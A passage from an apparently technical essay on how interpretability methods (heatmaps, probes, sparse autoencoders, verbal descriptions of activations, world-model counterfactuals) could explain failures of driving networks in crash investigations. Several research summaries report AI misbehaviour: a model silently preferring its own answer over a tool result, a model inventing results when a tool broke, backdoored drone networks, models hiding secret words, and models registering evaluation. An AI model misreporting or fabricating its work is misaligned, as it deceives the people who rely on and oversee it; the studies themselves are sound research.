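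In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images. The maps that failed the checks looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without any training. An investigator could easily have found such a map convincing, because it highlights the object a person would look at.

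Later work qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images used in the test. When each image contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) repeated the random-weights check on three detectors and found that the choice of detector mattered more than the choice of method. On the paper's sensitivity scale, the newest detector scored 7 with all four methods, while the oldest scored as low as 1. These scores are partly subjective and rest on 15 images, but they are a good reason to run the check on the network from the crashed car instead of relying on a method's reputation.

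Passing the check shows only that a heatmap depends on the network's weights, so the heatmap can still misrepresent the network's decision.

### Changing the map without changing the decision

A heatmap can also change while the network's decision stays the same. Adebayo and colleagues cite two groups, led by Ghorbani and Kindermans, that deliberately manipulated explanations. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, cites two more groups that altered heatmaps by changing the image too slightly for a person to see.

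If every pixel in the edge filter's patch becomes brighter by 10, the activation is still exactly 20. But with a black baseline, integrated gradients now gives each pixel on the dark side an attribution of about −9.2 instead of −0.8.

Researchers chose the most harmful pixel changes, and such tampering is unlikely before an ordinary crash. The practical risk is that investigators will replay slightly wrong images through the network, for example because of compression or a missing colour correction. The replay could then reproduce the original label but not the original heatmap.

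Different methods can also disagree about the same network and input, and there is often no correct map to check them against. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a case in which SHAP and integrated gradients gave different answers and the researchers who found the disagreement could not say which was right. A manufacturer that can choose freely among methods, baselines and target boxes can probably find a map that suits its account of the crash.

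### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues proved limits on what anyone can infer from two of the most popular methods, SHAP and integrated gradients. Both are complete, which means the attributions add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline (or its average output, if there are several baselines). Both are also linear, so if a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the attribution it would have had on its own. People often recommend the methods because of these properties.

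The trouble is easiest to see with a single input. Suppose a network's "vehicle" score depends only on the brightness of a tail light, which is 1 in the image and 0 in the baseline. The score is 0.5 in the image and 0 in the baseline, so any complete method must give the light an attribution of 0.5. But this is true of all three of these networks:

- In the first, the score rises steadily with brightness, so a slightly brighter light would raise it.
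- In the second, the score reaches 0.5 at half brightness and then stays level, so a slightly brighter light would change nothing.
- In the third, the score peaks at 0.8 and is already falling when the brightness reaches 1, so a slightly brighter light would lower it.

The attribution can't distinguish between them because it also reflects how the network behaves far from the actual image.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that adding more inputs does not solve the problem. They assume that the input can vary around its actual value, that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of interest, and that the type of network is flexible enough to represent functions made of straight segments. Ordinary deep networks meet these conditions. For any attribution and any behaviour near the image, there is then a possible network that has both. As a result, any rule that uses only the attribution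 to decide how the network behaves satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the share of networks with the behaviour that the rule identifies correctly, and specificity is the same share for networks without it, both in the worst case. A rule guaranteed to identify 70 percent of the networks with the behaviour can't be guaranteed to identify more than 30 percent of those without it, and random guessing does equally well.

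A positive attribution therefore doesn't show that more of the feature would have raised the score, and an attribution of zero doesn't show that the network ignored the feature. If SHAP gives a pedestrian's bicycle a value of zero, the bicycle may still have affected the label.

A worst case might be rare in practice, so the researchers also tested trained networks on eight datasets. They checked whether attributions could predict which way the output would move when an input changed, and whether it would move much. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, including plain gradients, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. However, the image networks were small, and the test treated single pixels as features, whereas an investigator usually cares about a whole car or person.

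*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, tail lights and number plates usually appear together, so two equally accurate networks may depend on them to different degrees, and no single ranking can be right for both. This matters less when investigators want to understand the one set of weights in the crashed car than when they want to apply what they have learned to the next software version.

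None of these theorems says that a network's behaviour is unknowable. Plain gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes, and an investigator with a working replay can simply make the change in question and see what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test. For a single input, they show that n random trials detect a meaningful effect with a probability of at least

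1 − (1 − 2ε/Lδ)ⁿ

where ε is the smallest effect that matters, δ is how far the input may vary, and L is the steepest rate at which the output can change. If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, five trials give a probability of 92 percent. The number grows very quickly with more inputs, and ten pixels need roughly 20,000 trials. At 100 runs a second, that takes less than four minutes, but testing every combination of pixels in an image this way is out of the question. Investigators need some idea of where to start, and a heatmap can supply one.

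### Recent tests on pedestrians

Karim and colleagues compared their heatmaps with the eye movements of 12 people watching the same crash videos. This comparison tests whether a heatmap is plausible to people, but not whether it faithfully shows what the network was responding to.

Researchers now mostly use deletion tests to measure a heatmap's faithfulness. A program removes pixels a few at a time, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the network's score after each step. If the map is right about what mattered, the score should fall quickly, and the area under the score curve should be small.

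Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, ran this test on 600 pedestrians from two collections of video filmed from moving cars. The average area was 0.112 for D-RISE and 0.350 for EigenCAM, a quick method that summarises the activations in one layer regardless of which detection they belong to. D-RISE is slower because it uses random masking, but in this test its maps were much closer to what the detector used.

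The same study found a flaw in the test. Maps of weak detections appeared more faithful than maps of strong ones, mainly because a detection score that starts low leaves less area under the curve. For D-RISE, the correlation between this area and the starting score was between 0.70 and 0.82. A reader unaware of this effect could wrongly conclude that heatmaps work best for barely detected pedestrians, who are most at risk.

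When Florez-Zela compared only detections of similar strength, D-RISE maps for the same detector were still less faithful on one collection of videos than on the other, by 0.034 to 0.048 over most of the range of strengths. Good results from one city or camera therefore don't show that a method is reliable in the conditions of a particular crash. The study also covers only pedestrians the detector found, so it can't show how reliable the maps are for those it missed.

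Deletion tests have another weakness. An image with many pixels blacked out is unlike anything the network saw in training, and the score may fall sharply for that reason alone. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes an earlier benchmark that addressed this by retraining the network on the altered images. Several methods then did little better than a random ranking of pixels. *Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of AI in vehicles, instead uses a test called ROAD, which fills the gaps with values estimated from the rest of the image and needs no retraining.

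The high scores of the search methods also need some caution, because they partly reflect how closely the methods resemble the tests. The methods choose regions by adding and removing them and watching the detector's score, and the standard tests then add and remove the same regions.

Heatmaps have a good record of exposing crude errors. Petsiuk and colleagues trained a detector on images in which they had put a coloured dot at the corner of every fire hydrant. A dot on an empty background could then make the detector report a hydrant, and D-RISE's heatmap correctly highlighted the dot. They also cite other researchers who sorted a classifier's heatmaps into groups and discovered that it relied on a watermark in its training photographs.

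Attention to the background is not always an error, though. Petsiuk and colleagues found that detectors used taps to locate sinks, which is reasonable. *Det-LIME* (2026), which explains detections of seals, cautions that a heatmap centred on the background may accurately reflect a detector that uses the surroundings together with the animal.

### What an investigator may conclude

Suppose Ford's module had saved the exact camera input in Philadelphia, and a heatmap for the missed Elantra indicated that the person standing next to it was lowering the "vehicle" score. Investigators would have good reason to edit the person out of the input and run the network again to see whether it found the car. They could not yet list the person as a cause, because the map might come from a method that barely depends on the network's weights, and even an accurate map would not show that removing the person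 would raise the score enough to trigger braking.

If the map were blank at the tail lights, investigators could not rule out that the lights had influenced the network. Grad-CAM might have discarded evidence against a vehicle, integrated gradients might have ignored dark pixels because its baseline was black, and occlusion might have missed the lights because either one was enough on its own. It would be sensible to choose the methods, target box and baseline before anyone sees a map, run the random-weights check on the car's own network, and publish every map, including those that conflict.

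A bright patch on the Elantra itself would be harder to follow up, because a heatmap shows which part of the image influenced the network but not which property of that part. If the patch covered the rear of the car, the network could have been responding to the tail lights, the number plate, the shape of the bumper or the reflection of the Ford's headlights.

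## Can activations be translated into concepts a person understands?

To find out whether a network responded to tail lights or to the shape of a bumper, investigators would have to locate those properties among its activations. Each activation comes from one unit of the network. Training determines what a unit responds to, and a unit often responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats, programming code and people's names. A network also tends to spread a single concept over many units, so investigators can't tell from one activation whether the network registered a pedestrian.

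### Three features in two numbers

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) attributes both problems to superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has activations by storing each feature as a combination of activations.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, which can be negative, as they can in the lists that a transformer passes from layer to layer. It has to keep track of three features, so training gives each one its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two:

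| Feature present | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| Tail light | 1 | 0 |
| Road sign | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Pedestrian | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neither activation means anything by itself. If the first is −0.5, there could be a sign or a pedestrian, and telling which requires the second.

The next layer can still recover the features. It multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in a feature's direction, adds the products and replaces a negative result with zero. If only a pedestrian is present, the pedestrian reading is (−0.5 × −0.5) + (−0.87 × −0.87), or about 1. The readings for the sign and the tail light are both −0.5, so they become 0, which is correct because neither is present.

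Problems arise when features occur together. When a tail light and a sign are both in view, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and each feature appears at half its actual strength. When all three features are in view, the activations cancel to zero, the same result as for an empty road.

Superposition therefore works best for features that seldom coincide. In one experiment, *Toy Models of Superposition* gave small networks five features to store in two activations. When the features were common, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest, but when the features were rare enough, they stored all five. Crashes often involve rare sights, such as a person standing beside an unlit car on a motorway at night, so the features that investigators most want to read may well be the most entangled.

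### Labelling units by what excites them

The oldest way to interpret a unit is to run the network on many inputs, pick out those that activate the unit most, and look for what they have in common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces modern work on the insides of networks to a 2014 study that visualised AlexNet's filters.

A language model can now examine a unit's activations and label it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the usual procedure for text. The labelling model reads passages that activate the unit strongly, moderately and not at all, and writes a short description. It then uses the description to predict how strongly new passages will activate the unit. The description's score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

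Labels of this kind describe a unit best when it is highly active. Smith and colleagues note that weak activations often make no sense to a reader, and a unit that responds to pedestrians at full strength may respond to lamp posts at half strength. An investigator has to interpret whatever activation occurred in the crash, which may be far below the unit's maximum.

In *Towards AI Forensics*, Schneider and Breitinger (2020) tried to use activations as evidence without labelling any units. In their fictitious case, a delivery drone drops an object on a person. The neural network that reads the drone's camera should trigger a drop when it recognises a landing pad, but somebody may have retrained it to react to a chosen victim as well. The investigators have the network and a public set of pictures that should trigger a drop, but not the attacker's training data.

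To imitate this, Schneider and Breitinger trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 categories, and tampered with some of the training sets. They counted a unit as active for a group of pictures if its average activation for that group was more than one standard deviation above its average for all the training data. Then they checked which units were active for both a new group of pictures and the public pictures.

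On average, pictures similar to the legitimate trigger shared about one active unit with the public set, pictures similar to the attacker's target shared 0.03, and unrelated pictures shared none. The method also worked when investigators could see only whether each number in the computer's memory was zero and roughly which layer it came from. In that case, the averages were 2.14, 0.10 and 0.03, respectively.

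These overlaps separate the legitimate trigger from everything else, but they barely separate the attacker's target from unrelated pictures. The network's outputs separated those two better. The "drop" category had a median rank of 4 among the 97 categories for pictures like the target and 12 for unrelated ones. The networks also misclassified 44 percent of the pictures, so they were much weaker than any network used in a car.

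The study tested whether someone had tampered with a network, which is easier than explaining why an untampered one failed. But engineers could use the same comparison after a crash, to check whether the units active in the Philadelphia frames were the ones normally active for stopped cars. A mismatch would show that the network processed this car unusually, but not what was unusual about it.

### Testing for one concept at a time

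When investigators already have a concept in mind, they can search for it in all the units at once. To build a linear probe for stopped cars, engineers collect pictures with and without stopped cars, run the network on them and save the activations of one layer. They then train a list of weights w and a constant b so that the score

s = w · h + b

is high when a stopped car is present and low when there is none. Here h is the list of activations, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Superposition is much less of an obstacle to a probe than to a person reading single units. In the example with two activations, the weights −0.5 and −0.87 already form a probe for pedestrians.

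The same weights can serve as a concept vector, a direction in which the activations move when there is more of the concept. The dot product of this vector and the gradient of an output shows whether moving the activations slightly in that direction would raise the output. Suppose the vector for "tail light" is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient of the "vehicle" score is (2, −1). The dot product is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so slightly more "tail light" would raise the score. As with the gradients behind heatmaps, this is reliable only for small changes.

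Probes can be very accurate. In 2025, Smith and colleagues trained one on about 4,000 examples to detect harmful requests from the activations of Google's language model Gemma 2. They tested it on requests from other sources, disguised with tricks that were not in the training data. The probe scored above 0.999 on a scale where 1 means that it ranks every harmful request above every harmless one, and 0.5 is chance.

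But a probe picks up whatever distinguishes its two sets of examples. In an early version of the experiment, Smith and colleagues found that only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have told the sets apart by detecting question marks. If most of an investigator's pictures of stopped cars came from daytime traffic jams, the probe might detect daylight or heavy traffic instead. A probe also can't reveal a cause that nobody thought to test.

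### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Sparse autoencoders look for features without any labelled examples. An encoder turns a list of activations x into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activations from z. The decoder stores one direction per feature, multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results to get the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

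L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

where no strength zᵢ may be negative. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second makes every active feature costly, and a larger λ results in fewer of them. Many newer versions drop the second term and simply keep the k strongest features, setting the others to zero. Researchers then label the features as they would label units, by the inputs that excite them most.

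The penalty encourages readable features but doesn't guarantee the right ones. In the earlier example, a tail light and a sign together produce activations of 0.5 and 0.87. An autoencoder can rebuild these exactly from separate "tail light" and "sign" features, each at strength 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. It can also rebuild them from a single "tail light with sign" feature at strength 1, for a penalty of only λ. If the two often appear together, training favours the merged feature, even though the original network represents them separately.

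In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from features they had chosen, then measured how many of those features sparse autoencoders recovered. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent, although their reconstructions explained about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. This is possible because different sets of features can reconstruct the same activations about equally well.

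The features also depend on chance. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of large autoencoders on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. The autoencoders shared about 30 percent of their features. Two experts examining the same crash could therefore honestly list different features for the same network.

In Smith and colleagues' experiment, the best single feature from a sparse autoencoder couldn't separate harmful from harmless requests even in the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the simple probe on the disguised requests. Further training on conversations closed about half of the gap. The reconstruction was part of the problem, since even a full linear probe was less accurate on the rebuilt activations than on the originals.

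### Features inside driving networks

Two groups applied sparse autoencoders to end-to-end driving models in 2026, with better reconstructions than researchers usually get from language models. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, examined GTRS, a model that scores many candidate paths and picks the best. They trained several autoencoders on the layer just before the scoring, then measured how well GTRS drove when it had to use the rebuilt activations:

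| Features | Active at once | Variation explained | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.552 |

The autoencoder with the most accurate reconstruction did not produce the best driving. The part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct can evidently contain information the planner needs, so an investigator can't treat a 99.5 percent reconstruction as a nearly complete account of the decision. The version with the best driving score was also harder to interpret in one respect, because its individual features matched the car's speed, acceleration and route command less closely than those of the 256-feature version.

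Motzkus and Bernhard labelled features by the scenes that activated them most and grouped features that tended to be active together. One group responded to intersections and lane markings, and another to following other traffic. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. These descriptions are closer to what an investigator wants than a bright patch on a heatmap, but they caution that giving every feature a clear meaning is generally not feasible.

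In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler planner with one forward camera, which receives the planned route as an input. Its features fell into four groups, and they could tell from the most active group whether the route went straight, left or right with 98.3 percent accuracy. This is less impressive than it sounds because the planner was already given the route. When they varied the inputs separately, the route and the car's recent motion accounted for 67 percent of the variation in the features. The camera image accounted for 14 percent alone and another 18.5 percent in combination with the other inputs.

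The image did matter in individual scenes. When Gagvani and colleagues edited a green traffic light to red, a small set of features changed sharply and the planner planned to stop instead of driving on. Investigators could find the features relevant to a crash by editing the recorded image and seeing which features change.

### From features to circuits

Researchers who study circuits trace the weights between features in successive layers to see how the network computes one feature from others, which a list of features doesn't show. In InceptionV1, an image network, one circuit detects cars. Its car unit has positive weights from units in the previous layer that detect windows, car bodies and wheels, and the weights favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. A person can therefore see from the weights why the unit responds to cars.

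Translating activations becomes difficult just one layer later in the same circuit, where the network spreads "car" over several units that respond mainly to dogs. Someone inspecting those units one at a time would probably label them as dog detectors and conclude that the network no longer represented the car.

Attribution graphs extend the idea to a single decision of a language model. Researchers first replace parts of the model with a sparse substitute whose features they can label. For one input, they estimate how much each active feature contributed to every later one. If a feature has strength 3 and its connection to a later feature has weight 0.5, it contributes 1.5. Removing the small contributions leaves a graph that runs from the input to the output.

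*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used such a graph to examine a misreported result. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The graph contained a feature for "ends in 91" that was active while the model was still reading the question, and a feature for "ends in 92" at the tool's result. Both contributed to the answer, the first more than the second. The model had worked out the sum in advance and gave its own result more weight than the tool's.

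That finding is close to ideal for an investigator of AI agents, because it identifies two competing sources and shows which one prevailed. Such clear results are uncommon. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2025 that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An investigator can't choose an easier prompt if the graph for the accident is unreadable.

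In driving models, the published circuits are shorter. Motzkus and Bernhard connected the features in their autoencoder directly to the parts of GTRS that score each path for collisions, progress, lane keeping and traffic lights. For paths likely to hit the car ahead, the "car ahead" features influenced the collision scores much more strongly, as they should. But one of these features also influenced the traffic light score. The researchers think the model learned this because a car close in front often means there is an intersection. A flaw like this could matter on a road where traffic has stopped for some other reason, and a log of outputs would not show it.

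### Models that describe activations in words

The newest approach replaces the list of features with ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic train two copies of a language model together. The first, the verbaliser, receives a list of activations h and writes a short text z about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activations as R(z). Training minimises the average of

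‖h − R(z)‖²

so a description earns a better score if it contains what the reconstructor needs. The finished systems explained 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations. Nothing in the formula requires the text to be readable or true. The researchers keep it readable by first training both models on summaries of ordinary text, and by penalising the verbaliser if it strays too far from its earlier style.

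The descriptions have already led engineers from activations to a fault they can repair, which few methods in this field have done. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained an obvious hint such as the word "vodka". The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

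Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser's descriptions also made many false claims about the text in front of the model, at a rate that stayed roughly the same throughout training. For example, a description of a passage about Korean history might name a Korean king the passage doesn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Investigators can check claims about the text against the transcript, but they have no such check for claims about what the model "believed" or "suspected".

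In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the errors by letting the verbaliser read many layers at once and rewarding accurate claims for a short period at the end of training. Rewarding accuracy throughout training also made false claims rarer, but mainly because the descriptions became vague. With more ordinary training, some test results improved at first and then got worse, even as the reconstruction kept improving.

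One of those tests resembles an incident with an AI agent. Bazzani and Mossing gave a small model clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. Descriptions of the activations behind the invented result sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". Only about 1 percent of transcripts without an invented result led to the same finding. But the results varied so much between training runs that they did not use this test to compare versions.

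An activation oracle is a related tool that answers questions about another model's activations. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, report that oracles tend to be vague and to make things up, and that better training improved their abilities only marginally. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) shows that an oracle can also be unable to detect a particular concept, so its failure to mention that concept doesn't prove the concept was absent from the activations. Oracles normally give no measure of confidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that the best measure of confidence for free-text answers is how often twenty sampled answers agree.

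These tools can describe information in the activations that isn't in the prompt. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on copies of a model that others had trained to conceal different secret words ("moon", "ship" and "snow"). The prompts were identical and contained none of the three words, yet the descriptions included the right one at 14 to 27 percent of positions. The tools therefore can't only be guessing the nearby text from the activations and rewriting it, as sceptics suspect.

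Descriptions of activations may also attribute beliefs to a model without enough evidence. Descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations mentioned being tested more often in real tests than in ordinary use, and less often when researchers made the tests more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the same pattern would appear if the activations represented only that the prompt looked artificial. The checks didn't test whether the model believed it was being tested. An investigator would face the same problem with a description such as "the car assumed the lane was clear".

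All of these describers describe the activations of language models. Someone could train one for a driving model built around a language model, but they would need to check its descriptions against recorded scenes, and a false detail is harder to spot that way than by checking against a transcript.

### Complete readings and partial tools

Barez and colleagues distinguish an ambitious school, which aims at a complete account of how a network works, from a pragmatic one, which builds tools for particular tasks. The ambitious approach has produced real results, including the car circuit, and the argument for it is especially strong in accident investigation, because investigators can't rule out a cause unless they know they have looked everywhere. If a description captures 70 percent of the variation in the activations, the cause could be in the other 30 percent.

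Methods that need no labelled examples can also reveal causes that nobody suspected. Smith and colleagues noticed the question marks in their data because a sparse autoencoder had a feature for them. They doubt they would have found the problem with probes alone unless they had inspected the data by hand.

Smith and colleagues doubt that current autoencoders find a network's true concepts and are unsure whether such concepts exist. Even so, they argue that a decent approximation may be enough to debug a mysterious failure. After comparing sparse autoencoders with probes, they made basic research on the autoencoders a lower priority, but kept them as a tool and expected some of their faults to be fixable. They found one design promising, the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns general features first and specific ones later. In Motzkus and Bernhard's tests on GTRS, the largest Matryoshka autoencoder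 rebuilt the activations slightly better than the standard design, but the driving score was lower (0.524 instead of 0.552).

On this evidence, partial tools such as probes suit most crash investigations better for now. Investigators usually know what was on the road, so they can train a probe for it and check each layer. Sparse autoencoders and verbal descriptions are more useful when the obvious probes find nothing wrong and investigators need other possible causes to examine. But no current method can show that a network did not represent something, which limits how many possible causes investigators can rule out.

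### Present but not necessarily used

Even a correct reading of the activations can mislead an investigator who assumes that everything in them influenced the decision. A concept is present if someone can recover it from the activations, but the network used it if the output would have been different without it. Networks carry a lot of information that has little effect on a given output, and a good probe will find that information too.

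In one scene, Motzkus and Bernhard found that the most active features were not the ones that contributed most to the chosen path. One highly active feature represented yellow road markings at left turns, but it counted against the chosen path, which went straight. An investigator who looked only at the most active features might have reported the markings as a reason for driving straight.

Gagvani and colleagues compared how features respond to a scene with how they affect braking. They made edits that should cause a car to brake, such as adding a pedestrian or a stop sign, and recorded how each of the most responsive features changed. Then they artificially increased the same features and observed the braking. The two effects had the same direction in 61 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance. The correlation between them was 0.172, so the strength of a feature's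 response to a pedestrian only weakly predicts the strength of its effect on the brakes.

Language models show the same gap. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviours and edited the prompts to test what caused them. For example, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

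They then asked other models to predict which edits would change a behaviour. Some predictors had only the transcript, while others could also use an activation oracle, a verbaliser or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved the predictions. The verbaliser's descriptions almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that did change the behaviour. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had trained to hide something, so success in those tests may not carry over to ordinary failures.

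Better describers may not close this gap. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions could reveal when a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and none of their improvements raised the score. They suggest that the activations may not contain this information. Whether the model would have answered correctly without the hint depends on what happens in a different run, and the activations from one run need not show that.

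Suppose a probe had found the Elantra in the late layers of Ford's camera network in Philadelphia, even though the software registered no threat. The last layers might not have used that information, or they might have used it but given more weight to something else, such as the person standing beside the car. Engineers would address the first fault by changing how the network uses what it has already detected, and the second by training it on scenes with people near stopped cars. The activations up to the probed layer would be identical in both cases, so to tell the two faults apart, engineers would have to change the activations at that layer and rerun the layers after it.

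## Can an explanation be shown to be the cause?

To show that something caused a crash, investigators have to show that the crash would not have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. If a network missed a stopped car that it would have detected without a person standing next to it, then the person's presence was a cause of the miss.

Observation alone can't show that an explanation is the cause of a network's decision. Suppose a "person beside car" feature is strongly active in 45 of 50 night scenes in which a network misses a car, and in only 5 of 50 in which it finds one. The feature may be lowering the "vehicle" score. But people mostly stand beside cars that have broken down, and broken-down cars often have no lights on, so the missing lights may be lowering the score instead. Both explanations fit the counts, so to find out which is right, someone has to change the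 feature or the lights without changing the other, and run the network again.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs, and *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies it to recorded drives. The bottom rung is about what goes together, such as how often the network misses cars with people beside them. The middle rung is about what would happen in general if someone removed the people. The top rung is about a single past event, such as whether the network would have found this car on this night without this person. Answers from a lower rung don't generally settle a question on a higher one.

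The but-for test is counterfactual, which puts it on the top rung of the ladder of causation. Probes, feature labels and verbal descriptions of activations show only associations, which are on the bottom rung. Gradients go a little further because they predict the effect of a tiny change, but removing a person from a scene is a large change.

Pearl's method for counterfactuals, the top rung of his ladder of causation, has three steps. Investigators infer the circumstances of the event from everything on record, change one thing, and work out what follows with the rest kept as it was. An exact replay completes the first step for the network, because the input, the weights and the system's memory are all available. Nobody can do this with a human driver. The world around the car is also harder to rerun than the network.

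### Changing the scene

The simplest test is to edit the recorded image and rerun the network. With the exact camera input from Philadelphia, investigators could paint out the person beside the Elantra in one copy and light up the tail lights in another.

Such edits need controls, because painting out a person leaves a patch of invented road, and the network may react to the patch's texture or border. Investigators should therefore also paint out something that ought to make no difference, such as an equally large piece of empty hard shoulder. If the car reappears after both edits, the painting itself is probably responsible.

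An edited frame can show that the network would have detected the other car, but not that the crash would have been avoided. If the automated car had braked, its cameras would have been in a different place from where they were in the recording, so every later image would have to come from a simulator.

Engineers can build the simulation by hand, as Volvo did after the Tempe crash. They can also use a world model, a network trained on recorded driving that generates video of what the cameras would see next. *HelloWorld* (2026) presents a world model with 2 billion weights. The model can change both the car's path and the contents of the scene.

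Zhang and colleagues argue that the usual way of running these models doesn't answer the but-for question. An engineer supplies the recording up to some moment and a new path for the car, and the model generates a plausible continuation. It receives no information about what actually happened next. In symbols, the model estimates the first of these, while an investigator wants the second:

p(Y | H, a′)  and  p(Yₐ′ | H, F⁺)

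H is the recording up to the change, a′ is the new path, Y is the resulting video, and F⁺ is the rest of the original recording. If a car pulled out of a side street during F⁺, nothing would lead the model to include it in Y.

To measure the problem, Zhang and colleagues used CARLA, a conventional simulator that can replay the same traffic exactly. They ran each of 186 cases three times. The first run provided the "recording". In the second, the car accelerated, slowed or stopped instead, while the other vehicle behaved as before. In the third, the car made the same change, but the other vehicle did not make its manoeuvre. They then scored each world model's video from 0, if it resembled the third run, to 1, if it matched the second.

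Two well-known world models scored between 0.24 and 0.38 overall, depending on the model and the similarity measure. An investigator who used one of them to test whether earlier braking would have prevented a collision might therefore get a video in which the other car never appears, and conclude that braking would have worked.

The scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70 when the researchers used the whole recording. They estimated the distance to everything in it, moved it to where it would appear from the new camera position, and used the world model to fill in only what the camera hadn't recorded. This took less than two minutes per case. But each prediction covers only one second, while stopping from 62 mph takes about three seconds with the brakes fully on. During that one second, the other road users follow a script and don't react.

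Crashes are also the rarest events in world models' training data. *ReSim* (2025) reports that models trained only on expert driving produce futures that are consistently safe but inaccurate. With this bias, almost any repair tested in the model would appear to work. ReSim adds dangerous manoeuvres from a conventional simulator to the training data. *BranchDrive* (2026), a dataset for testing world models, starts several alternative actions from one shared history in a conventional simulator and measures how closely the replays match. Investigators should similarly check that their simulation reproduces the original crash and log before they change anything, because otherwise its other results would be of little use.

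### Finding out what failures have in common

Editing works when investigators have a suspect. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, developed a method for finding suspects. They tested it on three networks for cameras inside cars, two that classify which way a person's head is turned and one that locates facial features. Ford's driver monitoring performs a similar task. The method has four steps:

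1. Collect real photographs that the network got wrong, compute a heatmap for each from a layer inside the network, and group photographs with similar heatmaps.
2. For each group, search the settings of a program that draws faces, to find varied images that produce similar heatmaps. From these, find images that the network gets wrong and, for each, a very similar one that it gets right.
3. Let a rule-learning program compare the settings of the wrong and right images and write down a condition, for example that the head is turned more than 50 degrees to one side.
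4. Draw new images that meet the condition and retrain the network on them.

The pairs in the second step help to remove coincidences. A search might by chance produce only blue-eyed faces turned to the left. If the network gets a nearly identical blue-eyed face right once the head turns back a little, the rule-learning program has no evidence that the eyes caused the error.

The photographs fell into 31 groups. The search found matching images for 27 groups and failure-causing images for 26. The researchers suspect that the group lost at the last stage involved jewellery, which their simulator can't draw. A method like this can only find causes for which the simulator has a setting. If the real cause was a reflection that nobody programmed, the rule-learning program will either produce a condition from the settings it does have or produce none.

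Fahmy and colleagues tested the 26 conditions by drawing 500 new images for each, with settings chosen at random within the condition. For 25 of the conditions, the network did significantly worse than on images drawn without any condition. In the most extreme case, accuracy was 6 percent instead of 87. In the mildest case for the same network, it was 80 percent, so the network was still right on most images that met the condition.

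### Changing the inside

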